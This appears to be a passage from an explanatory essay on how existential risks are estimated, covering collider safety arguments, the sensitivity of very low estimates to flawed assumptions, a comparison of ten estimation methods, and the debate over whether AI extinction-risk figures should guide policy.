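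The possibility that an argument is wrong matters most for the smallest figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at the Oxford conference of 2008. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number on its own. Several independent arguments can be more reliable together, because all of them would have to fail. Mangano and a colleague had three for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. The first was that any black holes it produced should evaporate. The second was that if they didn't evaporate, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, so natural ones would already have done visible damage. The third was that if black holes neither evaporated nor kept their charge, dense stars would not have survived as long as they have.

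### Low figures for natural risk

The ceiling of 1 in 870 per century is high enough that this kind of doubt barely changes it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument from survival is unsound, and that if it is, natural risk is 1% per century. Even if the risk were otherwise at the ceiling, the total would rise only from 0.115% to about 0.12%.

Confident estimates far below the ceiling are more sensitive to mistaken assumptions. Salotti put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes extinction in the next century at about 2 in a trillion, assuming that only objects around 100 km across could cause it. Asteroids over 5 km hit the Earth about once in 330,000 centuries. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that any asteroid that size would kill everyone, that possibility alone adds 3 in a billion to the long-run risk per century, 1,500 times his figure. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight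 reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid comes, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the chance that people would deflect it.

The survival record also limits how much such errors can matter, because it sets a separate ceiling on natural risk that holds even if a calculation about volcanoes or asteroids is wrong. Suppose a source's total for natural risk has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the true risk is at the ceiling. Pamlin and Armstrong's ratio of technological to natural risk, with AI at 10%, then falls from 39,000:1 to about 7,000:1, while the superforecasters' ratio falls only from 76:1 to 67:1. The largest ratios are therefore the least trustworthy, but technological risk still exceeds natural risk. Natural pandemics are a partial exception, because the record sets no firm limit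 on their risk if modern travel has made them worse.

Low estimates of technological risk have no such protection. Fodor's estimate of 2 in a million for an engineered pandemic is the product of five guesses. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his calculation leaves out an important route to disaster, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is right in that case, the total risk becomes about 1 in 28,000, or 18 times as high. The same doubt would barely change an estimate of 5% or 10%, though larger doubts could move it in either direction.

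### Ten methods compared

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating existential risk on four criteria, including rigour (making good use of the evidence), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply the method) and utility (whether the results help people to choose and explain policies).

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
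| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
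| Weighted surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A Bayesian network is a chart of linked causes that, unlike a fault tree, can show how one failure makes another more likely. Weighted surveys count some people's answers more than others', for example the answers of people who did well on test questions. Structured elicitation includes training the experts and using procedures such as the Delphi method.

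No method comes out best overall. The three with the highest ratings, Bayesian networks, adapted models and structured elicitation, are also among the hardest to use, and nobody had yet applied a Bayesian network to existential risk. Most of the famous numbers, including those of Leslie, Rees and the 2008 survey, come from lower-rated methods. The ratings are informal judgements, and the reviewers were less sure of some than of others. The reviewers also stress that people can apply any of the methods well or badly. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty accurately, but few of those who published estimates reported having done any.

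Beard and colleagues particularly wanted more structured elicitation, and the 2022 tournament was the largest attempt at it so far. The tournament showed much more clearly than any earlier survey why people disagree, but the disagreement remained, which suggests that a better procedure cannot make up for missing evidence.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on estimates of the risk from AI, though not to making such estimates as an academic exercise. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a trusted theory, or having a good record. Asteroid forecasts can use both past events and theory, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics shows roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture. They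 argue that forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar events, no theory and no relevant record.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI, partly on grounds of political legitimacy. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that an expert's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. Limits on openly released AI models, for example, would burden people who may reasonably reject the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, since people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

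Officials who are not used to numerical risk estimates can also misread them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call people optimists only if their estimates were about a thousand times lower. They fear that experts put precise numbers on vague worries, and that policymakers then take only a vague worry from those numbers.

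Amanda Shendruk made a blunter version of the argument in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), after Hubinger's remarks that September. She calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging many baseless numbers yields another baseless number. She also thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as fraud with faked videos. But she goes too far in writing that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* reports that experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public on the tournament's early questions, though this doesn't show whether they are also better at estimating extinction risk.

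Grace replies that governments have to guess. Whether they rush a technology or regulate it, they are betting on how large its benefits and harms will be. Where there is no trustworthy model, she prefers the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She thinks the right response to stated guesses is often to study the danger more closely instead of acting on the exact figure.

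The collider example shows how a decision can imply a probability. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that an experiment was acceptable if it caused no more than 1,000 deaths on average. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth could then be no higher than 1 in 6.5 million. Anyone who accepted that limit and approved the experiment was implicitly treating the risk as no higher than that.

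Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a judgement of this kind themselves. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. They had already answered part of this objection by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. Similarly, Sagan wrote in 1983 that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about lesser matters. But deciding who must justify a policy doesn't remove the need to judge what the policy would do.

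In practice, the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt measures that make sense across a range of possible risks and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. How much the numbers matter depends on the measure. Suppose a safety programme is justified if the risk from AI this century is above 0.1%. The tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) would both support it, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight. But if a long halt to AI development were justified only by a risk above 2%, the experts alone would support it.

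Such thresholds also depend on how much a measure would reduce the risk, which an estimate of the total risk doesn't measure. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this reduction is especially hard to estimate for AI. With an asteroid, one can compare the risk with and without an attempt to deflect it. But companies work on making AI reliable as a normal part of building a product, so there is no clear baseline without any safety work.

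Beard and colleagues recommend publishing estimates as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, with one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how confident the scientists are in that judgement, given the evidence and how far they agree. This would meet part of the critics' complaint. A low probability of extinction from natural causes could then carry high confidence, while a figure for AI, whether 0.4% or 25%, would have to carry low confidence.
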